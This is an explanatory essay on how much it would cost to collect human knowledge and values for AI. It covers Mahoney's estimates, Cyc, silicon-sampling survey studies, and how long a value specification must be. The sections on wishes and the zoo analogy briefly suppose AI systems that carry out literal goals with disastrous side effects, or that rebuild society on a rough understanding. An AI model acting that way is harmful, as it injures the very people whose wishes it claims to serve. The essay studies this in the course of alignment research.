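Knowledge costs so much more because it has to come from billions of people. Mahoney is pricing several billion human-level intelligences, not just one. He assumes that each worker knows things nobody wrote down about a particular job, its customers and its equipment, and that a machine cannot fully replace the worker without that knowledge. He uses Landauer's estimate that each person knows about a billion bits. People can only supply this knowledge by speaking or typing, and somebody must pay for their time. Waiting does not reduce the cost much,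 because wages rise while hardware gets cheaper.

In the same 2019 discussion, Mahoney wrote that the world paid people $87 trillion a year for work that machines could not do. That was roughly the size of the whole world economy at the time, and wages are only part of the economy. At $87 trillion a year, a quadrillion-dollar investment would pay off in eleven and a half years, which an investor might think reasonable. Based on wages alone, it would take correspondingly longer.

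By December 2025, Mahoney had not changed his position. He wrote that his estimate might now be obvious, because three years of AI had "yet to put a dent in the job market". The lack of an effect on jobs is weak support for this explanation. Employers can be slow to adopt a new machine because of its reliability, its price, the law or their own habits, even if it has all the knowledge it needs.

### Reconstructing the sum

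The following sum is a reconstruction from Mahoney's published inputs, not his own working:

cost = people × (bits per person / R) × hourly wage / 3,600

Stating a billion bits at 15 bits per second takes about 67 million seconds, or 18,500 hours. The reconstruction assumes a wage of $5 an hour, based on a 2,000-hour work year and Mahoney's 2008 figure of $10,000 a year for the average cost of labour worldwide. Collecting one person's knowledge then costs about $93,000, and collecting it from 8 billion people costs $740 trillion. This is about three-quarters of $1 quadrillion, which fits his statement that collecting knowledge makes up most of the cost.

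The figures match less closely than they seem to. At the rate of 7 bits per second that Clark reports, the same calculation gives $1.6 quadrillion, more than Mahoney's total for everything. If Mahoney used a rate of 7, at least one of his other inputs must have been lower. He also expected the cost of labour to grow by 3 to 4% a year. By 2026 that growth would have raised $10,000 to between $17,000 and $20,000, and the total to between $1.3 and $1.5 quadrillion.

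Each person would need 18,500 hours, which is more than nine years of full-time talking. A billion bits of speech would fill a gigabyte of text, or about 1,700 novels of 100,000 words. Mahoney estimates that a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. To deliver a billion bits, the nurse would have to produce about as much language as she processes in her whole life.

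She could not put all of it into words. Mahoney notes that people can learn some things only without words, such as how to swim or what a particular person looks like. Landauer's tests included recognising pictures, and someone who can pick out which of two pictures they have seen before may be unable to describe it. The speed of speech is the wrong rate to use for such memories, and a machine would do better to watch her at work or show her photographs.

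### Which assumptions move the total

Most of what a person knows, other people know too. If only 1% of the billion bits is unique to each person, collecting that part takes about 185 hours and costs $926 per person, or $7.4 trillion for everyone. That is a hundredth of the first total and less than a tenth of Mahoney's figure of $87 trillion for a year's pay worldwide.

The 1% sum assumes that the other 99% costs nothing. Some of it does, because machines can read what people have already written, as Ben Goertzel objected in reply to Mahoney. But somebody still has to state any shared knowledge that exists only in people's heads. If k people know each such item and a questioner asks only one of them, the share of the full cost that remains is

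0.01 + 0.99/k

If each piece of shared knowledge is known to 1,000 people (k = 1,000), the total rises only from $7.4 trillion to $8.1 trillion. If it is known to only 10, the total rises to $81 trillion, and the shared knowledge costs nearly ten times as much to collect as the unique knowledge. Much knowledge about work is shared by so few people, such as how one ward arranges its night shifts. Both totals also depend on the questioner knowing whom to ask and never asking two people for the same thing.

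The table changes one assumption at a time from the starting total of $740 trillion.

| Changed assumption | Total in trillions of dollars | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one person in 1,000 | 0.74 | 1,000 times lower |
| Only 1% of the bits are unique, and the rest are free | 7.4 | 100 times lower |
| Speech at 39 bits per second | 285 | 2.6 times lower |
| Speech at 10 bits per second | 1,110 | 1.5 times higher |
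| Knowledge at 7 bits per second | 1,590 | 2.1 times higher |
| Pay of $20 an hour | 2,960 | 4 times higher |
| Only a tenth of what people say is useful | 7,400 | 10 times higher |
| Memory of 100 billion bits per person | 74,000 | 100 times higher |

The disagreement over how fast people speak matters little, because moving from 10 to 39 bits per second changes the total by a factor of about four, while the uncertainty about how much people remember and how much of it is unique spans several factors of ten. Steven Byrnes first proposed 100 billion bits as the limit on what an adult brain has learned. Combining that figure with the speed of speech would be unfair without considering how much of the information anyone could put into words.

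Knowledge and values differ most in the first row. To automate plumbing, a developer can interview a few thousand good plumbers and ignore the rest, because one plumber's knowledge of how to seal a joint is as useful as another's. But one nurse can't say whether another would give up her house for a few more years of life.

### What people have paid to collect knowledge by hand

These sums can be checked against projects in which people wrote down knowledge by hand. Cyc is a long-running attempt to enter common sense into a computer as statements in formal logic. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (Heist, Hertling and colleagues, 2020) puts its total development cost at $120 million. *How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimates that hand-made statements cost $2 to $6 each. At $120 million for 21 million statements, Cyc cost $5.71 per statement, near the top of that range.

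A rough conversion into bits lets us compare this cost with that of speech. OpenCyc, the free edition, has about 122,000 entities and 148 kinds of relation. A simple statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", names two entities and the relation between them. Choosing these at random takes about 41 bits (17 for each entity and 7 for the relation). At $5.71 a statement, each bit costs about 14 cents. Speech in the reconstruction costs about a hundredth of a cent per bit, which is 1,500 times less.

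Higher pay explains only part of this. If Cyc's staff cost $60 an hour, a statement of 41 bits would take nearly six minutes of work, a rate of 0.12 bits per second. This is much slower than talking because the staff had to decide what was worth stating, express it in logic and make it consistent with everything already in Cyc. Some of Cyc's statements are general rules, which contain more than 41 bits, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

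If knowledge had to be written in Cyc's form, Mahoney's estimate would be far too low. A billion bits at 14 cents each would cost $140 million per person. Text-trained models have removed much of that expense because they can learn from ordinary sentences, so nobody has to translate a plumber's explanation into logic. Someone still has to choose the questions and check the answers, and the reconstruction doesn't include the cost of either.

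Automatic methods were much cheaper than writing statements by hand even before such models. Paulheim found that they cost a small fraction as much per statement. DBpedia, for example, takes its statements mainly from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, using rules that volunteers write. Heist and colleagues count 854 million statements in it, compared with 2.2 million in OpenCyc. Writing 854 million statements by hand at $2 to $6 each would cost $1.7 to $5.1 billion. The saving depends on unpaid Wikipedia editors having already entered the facts, and these methods can't extract anything that nobody has written down.

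### Paying people for answers and comparisons

AI developers who hire people to write answers or compare responses pay much more than $5 an hour. Pay varies by country and skill, but illustrative rates are $20 an hour for general raters and $100 for doctors or lawyers. The 185 hours of unique knowledge would then cost $3,700 a person at the general rate or $18,500 at the specialist rate. For 8 billion people, the totals would be about $30 trillion and $148 trillion, although nobody would need to pay everyone the specialist rate.

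The cost per bit depends more on the task than on the wage. A rater who earns $20 an hour and takes 30 seconds to compare two responses costs 17 cents per comparison. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, so the price is at least 17 cents per bit, which is close to Cyc's. If the rater makes the wrong choice one time in ten, a comparison conveys at most 0.53 bits, and the price rises to at least 31 cents per bit.

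Written answers can be cheaper by this measure. If a doctor on $100 an hour takes an hour to write and check a 300-word answer, the answer has about 1,800 characters, or about 1,800 bits. Each bit costs 5.6 cents, a third of what a bit from the general rater costs, although the doctor earns five times as much. But many of the doctor's bits may repeat what the model learned from medical textbooks, while a well-chosen comparison can settle the exact point the model is unsure about.

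| Way of collecting | Assumed pay per hour | Bits per second, at most | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, in the reconstruction | $5 | 15 | 0.01 cents |
| Specialist's written answer | $100 | 0.5 | 5.6 cents |
| Statement in Cyc | $60 | 0.12 | 14 cents |
| Comparison of two responses | $20 | 0.03 | 17 cents |

Workers have good reason to demand payment for explaining their jobs to a machine that will replace them. People may tell their own assistant what they care about for free, because they benefit from the result, so the limit is their patience. The smaller estimate, 185 hours, is more than a month of full-time work, and very few people would answer questions for that long before letting an assistant do a task such as booking a holiday.

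## How much of what people value can be learned from text?

In February 2019 Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project to build human-level AI, replied that Mahoney's limit on the speed of collecting knowledge "obviously makes no sense". His example in *The future of AGI* was face recognition software, which had learned from many photographs at once. He wrote that once software understood language well enough, it would learn by reading the web, and nobody would have to type in knowledge for it.

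Text-trained models have since proved Goertzel right about knowledge that people had already written down. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts the training text of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, at 11 trillion words. By the same blog's estimate, a person has encountered about 150 million words by the age of 20, so Llama 3's training text contained about 73,000 times as many.

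But people typed nearly all of those words at ordinary human speed. A model can read them quickly because billions of people have already written them, mostly for their own reasons and at no cost to the developer. Mahoney's speed limit still applies to whatever people have not written down. We can't tell from the success of text-trained models how much they have left unwritten, or how much of it concerns values.

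### What people share, a model need learn only once

A model can learn efficiently from text because people have so much in common. If a million people know that ice is slippery, the model can learn it from any one of them. It can likewise learn values that nearly everyone shares, but this efficiency falls quickly as people disagree more.

If 99% of patients want their doctors to be frank, learning this from text removes 92% of the one bit of uncertainty that a system would otherwise have about each patient. If 60% would rather die at home and 40% in a hospital, knowing the split removes only 3%.

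Knowing which group a patient belongs to helps somewhat. Suppose half the patients are old and prefer home by 80 to 20, and the other half are young and prefer the hospital by 60 to 40. The overall split is still 60 to 40 for home, but knowing each patient's age group lowers the average uncertainty from 0.97 bits to 0.85, or about 13%. Even with this difference between the groups, which is larger than usual, most of the uncertainty remains because people within each group disagree.

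Much of the text that shows what people value was written for other purposes. A hotel guest who complains that a cleaner walked in without knocking expresses a wish for privacy that no questionnaire asked about. A criminal code ranks wrongs by their penalties. Novelists describe motives that people would hide from an interviewer, and reviews show which characters readers forgave. In advice columns, people present real dilemmas and strangers argue about them, often giving reasons that would apply to other cases.

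These sources are also biased. Laws reflect the values of people with the power to make them, and people rarely complain in writing unless they expect someone to read it. A model trained mainly on such material would learn a lot about what people object to but less about the ordinary arrangements they are content with.

### Four days of talk

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the stock of public text from the average length of a web page and the size of Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages. Its revised figure for 2024 is 510 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. At the paper's rate of 0.8 words per token, this is about 400 trillion words. The uncertainty range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

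People say far more than this. Fortune (2026) reports that Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl combined 22 studies of 2,197 people, mostly in the United States, and put the latest average at 12,792 spoken words a day. In the University of Arizona's *Are we talking less?*, Mehl explains that the studies date from 2005 to 2019 and that the daily average fell by 338 words each year. If all 8 billion people spoke 12,700 words a day, they would say about 102 trillion words a day, matching the indexed web in four days, and 37,000 trillion words a year.

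| Body of text | Trillions of words | Time for everyone to say as many |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's training text | 11 | 2.6 hours |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 104 | 1 day |
| Indexed web | 408 | 4 days |
| Messaging apps | about 800 | 8 days |
| Whole web, including pages outside search engines | 2,480 | 24 days |

The extrapolation to the whole world is rough, since babies don't talk and Americans may talk more or less than other people. But even if the estimate were about 90 times too high, a year of talk would still match the indexed web.

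But the number of words is a poor measure of what a reader could learn from them. A family that discusses dinner every evening says thousands of words a week that add little to what a model could guess. Much of the text on the web is also repetitive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. They expect developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets keep growing as they have. After that, developers would have little more public text to add, though models could still learn more from the existing text by processing it better.

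These figures can also be used to test Goertzel's reply against Mahoney's billion bits per person. The indexed web has about 2 × 10¹⁵ characters, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bits at one bit per character. Divided equally among 8 billion people, this comes to 255,000 bits each, which is about half a novel and 0.03% of a billion bits. Text could therefore cover everything people know only if the average item of knowledge were shared by about 4,000 people and nothing on the web were repeated. Far more people than that share knowledge of a language. That many might also know the layout of the retired nurse's old hospital, though it may never have been written down, but far fewer would know how she feels about her own house.

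### Survey answers from people nobody asked

Surveys can directly test what a model has learned about groups of people. In a method called silicon sampling, researchers describe a person or a population to a model and ask it to predict their survey answers. Wang (2026) recounts the early results in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reproduced the pattern of correlations among Americans' political answers. That year, Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those in US opinion surveys. The models best matched wealthy, educated and politically liberal Americans. Those models had already received human feedback, so the lean may not have come from text alone.

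Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, give the clearest measure of how good these predictions have become. They asked 16 models to predict what share of a population chose each answer, and then worked out how many randomly chosen people would predict the shares equally well:

r = V / G

Here r is the number of respondents the model is worth, V is the average variance of one person's answer, and G is the model's average squared error. For a question that divides people 60 to 40, a random sample of 100 people typically misses the true share by 4.9 percentage points, and a sample of 23 misses it by about 10.

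The test used 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including OpinionQA. The best model was worth 23 respondents.

| Source of the prediction | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Assuming that every answer is equally popular | 4 |
| Five small open models | 6–8 |
| Average of real answers to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Real answers from a different population | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 21 |
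| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 23 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 |

The models may have seen some of the older results during training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey, which suggests that it had memorised the results. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after training had ended for every model. On these, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. The scores rose because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

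These results convert roughly into bits. Halving the typical error narrows the answer by about one bit and takes four times as many respondents, so moving from a worth of r₁ to a worth of r₂ gains

½ log₂(r₂ / r₁) bits

By this measure, the best model gains 1.3 bits per question on the older surveys over assuming that every answer is equally popular. A poll of 1,000 people would gain another 2.7 bits, so reading provides about a third of the information that an ordinary poll does. But those 2.7 bits describe a whole population, and 1,000 short interviews cost far less than questioning everyone.

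The models also tend to make the same mistakes. Together, the 16 models were worth 25 respondents, but they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues think that the models draw on largely the same public record and miss the same things. If so, a good part of the error comes from residual information. But some of it must come from imperfect learning, because larger models do better than smaller ones.

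A few real answers improved the predictions more than extra models did. On a set of weekly US polls, adding 12 other models to Claude Fable 5.2 raised its worth by 1.5 respondents, while giving it the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised it by 7. Real results helped more when the model was predicting the answers of groups such as young voters or members of one party. Its worth rose from 27 members of the group to 163 when it was given the poll's overall result. Using that overall result as the prediction for every group was worth 15.

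Most of that improvement comes from cancelling errors that the model's predictions share. If a model overestimates support for a policy by ten points in the whole population, it tends to make the same error for young people. Subtracting its prediction for everyone from its prediction for the young removes the error, and adding this difference to the real overall result gives a good estimate for the young. Models have evidently learned more from text about how groups differ than about what a whole population thinks.

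Tests across Europe support the same conclusion. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 countries. On surveys of the kinds it had trained on, the model correctly predicted which way a group differed from a reference population 84% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did as well without that training, while a statistical model based on demographics was right 77% of the time.

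Wang tested how well two small open models could predict individuals' answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using 685 people from each of 30 countries. When the models were given only each person's sex, age and year of birth, their country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Further details about each person brought no consistent improvement, and the models could still barely tell one person's answers from another's within a country. Better models might do more with such details, but a demographic profile contains little information about individual opinions. Models that have interviewed the person predict much better.

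### Moral judgements and experiments

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. This suggested that a model could learn a lot about people's moral judgements from text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that familiar wording had helped the model. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter the meaning greatly. For example, in a scenario about a man who cut off an elder's beard, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him".

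In one study, 374 Americans and four models rated original and reworded scenarios on a scale from −4 to 4. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.4. For example, people gave 2.6 to campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 to campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted ones, while GPT-4o mini gave about 3.8 to both.

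All four models are several generations old, and current models may respond more accurately to the altered sentences. The experiment still shows why a high score on published scenarios is weak evidence. A model can do well on them by learning which phrases usually go with approval, and a new situation may combine those phrases differently.

Moral views also differ between countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models' moral judgments with two international surveys. Some models matched local views in many countries, while others' judgments were unrelated or negatively related to those views. On one of the surveys, no model did well in every country.

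Predicting the results of experiments is harder in one respect, because the model has to predict how people's answers will change when they read a different message. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects in 70 US survey experiments. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, and it remained accurate on studies that were not public when its training ended. On a second set of 15 very large studies, its correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

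GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This matters when a system has to weigh one consideration against another. It could correctly expect people to mind both a delay and a loss of privacy, but misjudge which they would accept to avoid the other.

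Models also have trouble with interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Many values have this form. For example, someone may want doctors to be frank with adults but not with frightened children.

How much a model has learned from text varies greatly between topics. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) compared a language model with a conventional machine-learning program trained on cases from a long-running survey of US households. The program needed about 20 cases to match the model at predicting hourly wages, but about 600 at predicting who owned a home. Because the value of reading can differ 30-fold between two facts about a household, a model's good score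 on political opinions is weak evidence of how well it would predict wishes about medical care.

Answers from people can fill some of these gaps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies it had never seen were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. The model had already been trained on a great deal of text, so the improvement is evidence that asking people can supply something that the text left out or that the model had failed to learn from it.

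### Knowing more than people can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, argued that computers had replaced bookkeepers sooner than cooks because nobody could state the rules that cooks follow, so programmers could not write them down. His examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly included breaking an egg over a bowl, developing a hypothesis and writing a persuasive paragraph.

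Text can convey tacit knowledge that nobody has stated. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, although no writer gave them a full set of rules. Autor himself described the general method, in which machines infer the unstated rules from examples of people following them. Similarly, most speakers cannot explain how they order adjectives, but their writing contains many examples of that order.

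Tacit values can also be learned from text. People who could not define cruelty still call some acts cruel and others merely strict, and a model that reads enough of these judgements can learn roughly where they draw the line. The only exceptions are tacit values that leave no examples in writing, such as how close someone likes to stand to a stranger or which tone of voice they find insulting. Nobody seems to have measured how much of what people value is of this kind.

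### Private lives and thinly recorded people

People often talk privately about what matters most to them. The nurse may have told her sister why she won't leave her house, but that conversation won't be on the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps hold about a quadrillion tokens, twice as many as the indexed web, and that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about the same number. They warn that training on this material would gravely violate its writers' privacy. Even more is lost in speech, because people say about 90 times as many words in a year as the indexed web contains, and hardly anyone writes them down.

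Some populations are poorly represented even in public text. Bang and colleagues found that the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on three sets of surveys covering Africa, Latin America and other populations with less presence online, compared with 49 on the new polls from mainly Western countries. The difference is 0.8 to 1 bit per question by the formula for bits. To reach the accuracy that reading alone gives for the new polls, a researcher would have to interview another 32 to 36 people about each question. Those interviews would cost little for one survey, but the researcher would have to know that they were necessary.

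The gaps exist within countries too. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an earlier study of Singapore, in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

When members of a group write little, a model learns about them mostly from what others write. Wang cites research in which models told to answer as a member of a group could repeat outsiders' portrayals of the group instead of answering as its members do. Using the group's own language does not fully solve this problem. In another study Wang cites, models favoured Western names and customs over Arab ones even when working in Arabic.

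### Minority views and the average person

A model can learn from text that a minority exists and still never give that minority's answers. Suppose that ten unrelated questions each divide a population 60 to 40, and that a model describes a typical person by always giving the more popular answer. Each answer will match 60% of the population, but all ten together will match only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

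Models do behave this way when researchers ask them to play one respondent at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that, across seven questions, a model gave the same answer in over 94% of attempts. Asking it directly what share of people would choose each answer cut the error by more than half. Much of the flattening in such simulations therefore comes from how researchers question the model, and the text did contain the minority view.

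However, a model can better match the share of people who give each answer without reproducing individuals' full sets of answers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used data from two US surveys to measure how far each real person's full set of answers was from that of the nearest simulated person. All six models left some real people without a close match. Under the main settings, they did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the real survey results, ignoring how a person's answers are related.

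A crude method can outperform a more sophisticated one because it produces unusual combinations of views, which some real people hold. A few devout men want higher taxes, looser drug laws and less immigration, but a simulation made up of typical conservatives and typical liberals would include no one like them. An assistant that relied on such a man's church attendance to guess what he values would get several of his values wrong.

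### What people publish and what they want

People don't write down a fair sample of what they want, because some wishes are embarrassing, some are too ordinary to mention, and some seem unpopular. No one seems to have directly measured how much published writing differs from private wishes, but research on what people believe about each other suggests that the difference could be large.

*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people guessed that only 43% would. If supporters keep quiet because they think they are in a minority, anyone who learns about public opinion by reading public discussion will underestimate support.

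The size of the gap varies between countries. In Guinea, 84% of people were willing to contribute and in France 51%, yet people in both countries guessed that about 39% of their compatriots were. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four fairly small models to predict these guesses. When the models were given only a country's name, their predictions correlated with the actual guesses at between −0.12 and 0.10. Adding data on age, income, education and climate hardly helped, but supplying the real share of people willing to contribute raised the correlations to between 0.46 and 0.67.

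A country's reputation can mislead a reader in a similar way. Wang points to research from 2005 in which people agreed about the character of various nations, but their descriptions did not match the average personality of the people who lived there. A model that has read many such descriptions may predict a country's survey answers from its stereotype. Some stereotypes are roughly accurate, so a correct prediction does not show whether the model has learned the stereotype or what people in that country value.

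The survey figures also have a weakness, because respondents could say they would give 1% of their income without having to pay it. Some of the 69% who said yes might refuse if they were actually asked for the money, so their neighbours' lower guess may be closer to the share who would pay.

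## How long must a specification of human values be?

A model's builders must tell it which values to act on, however much it has learned from text. Whatever they use to do this, such as a description, a set of examples or a document, is a specification. Estimates of the length required range from about a hundred bits to several trillion, because the people making them assume different things about what will read the specification and which mistakes are acceptable.

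### Wishes with something left out

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, tells a story about a device that brings about any outcome its owner can describe. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The owner wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he tells the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The device makes the gas main explode, which flings her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Each correction leaves other disasters he has not thought of, because he cares about much more than her position. He wants her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and he would give up the family dog to save her but not another person's life.

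Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A description of every judgement a person would make must be finite, since the brain is finite, but he expects it to be long. In 2024 he suggested a length of a few tens of thousands of bits and used 13,333 as an example. He was confident only that the number is between a hundred and a billion.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates three claims:

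- Intrinsic complexity: value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates.
- Incompressibility: attempts to reduce those facts to one principle fail.
- Fragility: a specification with a small part missing may lose nearly all the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of it, for example if the missing part said that someone must be conscious to enjoy it.

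To support the claim that human values are intrinsically complex, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. A powerful machine that maximised happiness alone would not need to give people freedom if it could keep their brains in permanent bliss. Freedom might still seem to matter only as a means to happiness, because these values often go together in ordinary life, and giving people a little more freedom usually makes them happier.

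The argument for incompressibility is weaker, because it relies on a fact about strings picked at random. Arbital points out that very few strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990, which is true because there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such strings and fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less. But human values are not random, and neither is English text, which compresses about eightfold. The many failed attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure, are better evidence for incompressibility.

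The best-known statement of fragility is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). It describes a mind that has almost every human value but lacks a dislike of repetition, and so might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares such an omission to getting one digit of a ten-digit telephone number wrong, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

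Readers disagreed from the start. In the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because people judge it by the values it gave them. Another reader compared human values to the rule that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. The rule had 8,000 parts, but the reader argued that if someone deleted them all, engineers could work out an equally good rule from the single aim of winning at chess. Human values might likewise be details that follow from a simpler goal. The reply was that people care about the details of their values for their own sake. Friendship may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but few people would give it up for a more efficient way of surviving.

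### A manual for keeping humans

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates the length of a rough specification by analogy with zookeeping. Zookeepers keep most animals alive, and even breed them, without a complete account of what the animals want. A capable AI could probably learn to look after one species from ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which come to about 100 megabytes. The post guesses that raising a child takes a similar amount of learned information. Its estimates range from 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes, and the high end allows for a hundred large illustrated books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology.

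These are file sizes, and the files contain less information than that. Twenty 1,000-page books, with 3,000 characters a page, have 60 million characters. At the one bit per character that Mahoney uses for English, they contain about 60 million bits of information, or 7.5 megabytes.

People might hate living in a zoo, and the post accepts that zoo animals do not live very well. It claims only that a zoo would be much better than extinction, provided it could improve. Humans could help improve it because, unlike pandas, they can say what is wrong. A keeper who started with the twenty books could keep learning from their complaints. The short specification is therefore a starting point for a system that keeps asking questions, and the post's author suspects that a finished account of human values would be vast. The system must also be cautious, because if it rebuilt society while its understanding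 was still rough, it could do great damage before anyone could complain.

The post also disputes the comparison with telephone numbers. Digits are arbitrary, so a number with one wrong digit belongs to a stranger. Knowledge of how to look after people has more structure, and most of it is minor detail. A fault in an airliner's reading lights can't kill everyone on board the way an engine fault can. If the same is true of values, someone who gets 99.9% of them right is probably wrong only about small things.

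The word "probably" matters here. In the post's own example, a doctor could memorise 99.99% of a medical textbook and still kill patients by believing that large doses of strychnine cure colds. Yudkowsky claimed that some omissions are fatal, and the post agrees. They differ over how many parts of a specification are fatal to omit, and over whether its writers would know which parts need the most care.

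### The genome as a ceiling

Some values are largely innate, such as a liking for sweet food or a parent's attachment to a baby. The size of the human genome sets a loose upper limit on how much information these values can contain. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the limit is about 6.2 billion bits.

The true amount must be far smaller, because most of the genome has little or no effect on what people want. The post on Kolmogorov complexity suggests that this may make the ceiling ten to a hundred times too high, which would lower it to between 60 and 620 million bits. But the genome leaves out everything people learn. The retired nurse was born able to form attachments, but no gene specifies which house she is attached to.

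The genome would be almost useless as a specification, because a computer would have to simulate human bodies growing up together in a society to work out from the genome what people value. The twenty books on zookeeping state some of the results, so a reader can use them with far less computation. This is also why the post's high estimate can be more than a thousand times the genome's size.

Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% the same, so innate values should be mostly the same too, and a system needs to learn them only once. Even if people had to supply all 6.2 billion bits of the genome by answering questions, 8 billion people sharing the work would each supply less than one bit. If a billion bits differed from person to person, everyone would have to supply a billion bits. Innate values therefore add almost nothing to how much each person must be asked, however complex those values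 are.

### What the reader already knows

For a reader who already had a library, a much shorter list of titles could replace the twenty books. Picking one title from a catalogue of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so a list of all twenty takes about 530. The list is a complete specification only for a reader who can find the books, understand them and recognise that it should act on them.

A single word also takes far fewer bits to write than to understand. "Honest" has six letters, which is about 6 bits of English text. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that knowing what such a word means takes about 300 bits. A document that tells a model to be honest relies on the model to supply the rest.

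Arbital's claim about complexity concerns an AI that its builders must complete in advance and that can't take advice from people afterwards. An instruction to find out what people value and act on it could be much shorter than a list of values. However, according to Arbital, no known formal proposal for such an instruction had survived criticism as of 2017.

AI developers have since published specifications in ordinary English. The constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models had about 2,700 words in 2023, and the January 2026 version has about 23,000. At six characters a word and one bit per character, the older version contains about 16,000 bits, close to Yudkowsky's example, and the newer one about 138,000. A person could read the newer one aloud in two and a half hours. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, had about 63 pages. At 450 words a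 page, that is about 28,000 words, or 170,000 bits.

These documents describe how a model should behave and leave it to learn much of what individual users want. So 138,000 bits is roughly how much one developer thought worth telling a model already trained on most of what people have published, not the size of human values. The developer also trained the model on a great deal of other material.

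A specification can consist of examples instead of a written document. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a language model from Meta on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a model gets almost all its knowledge from its first training on text, and that later training mostly teaches it what style to answer in. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, or some 3.6 million bits of text. The model learned far fewer bits than that, because it could already predict much of the text.

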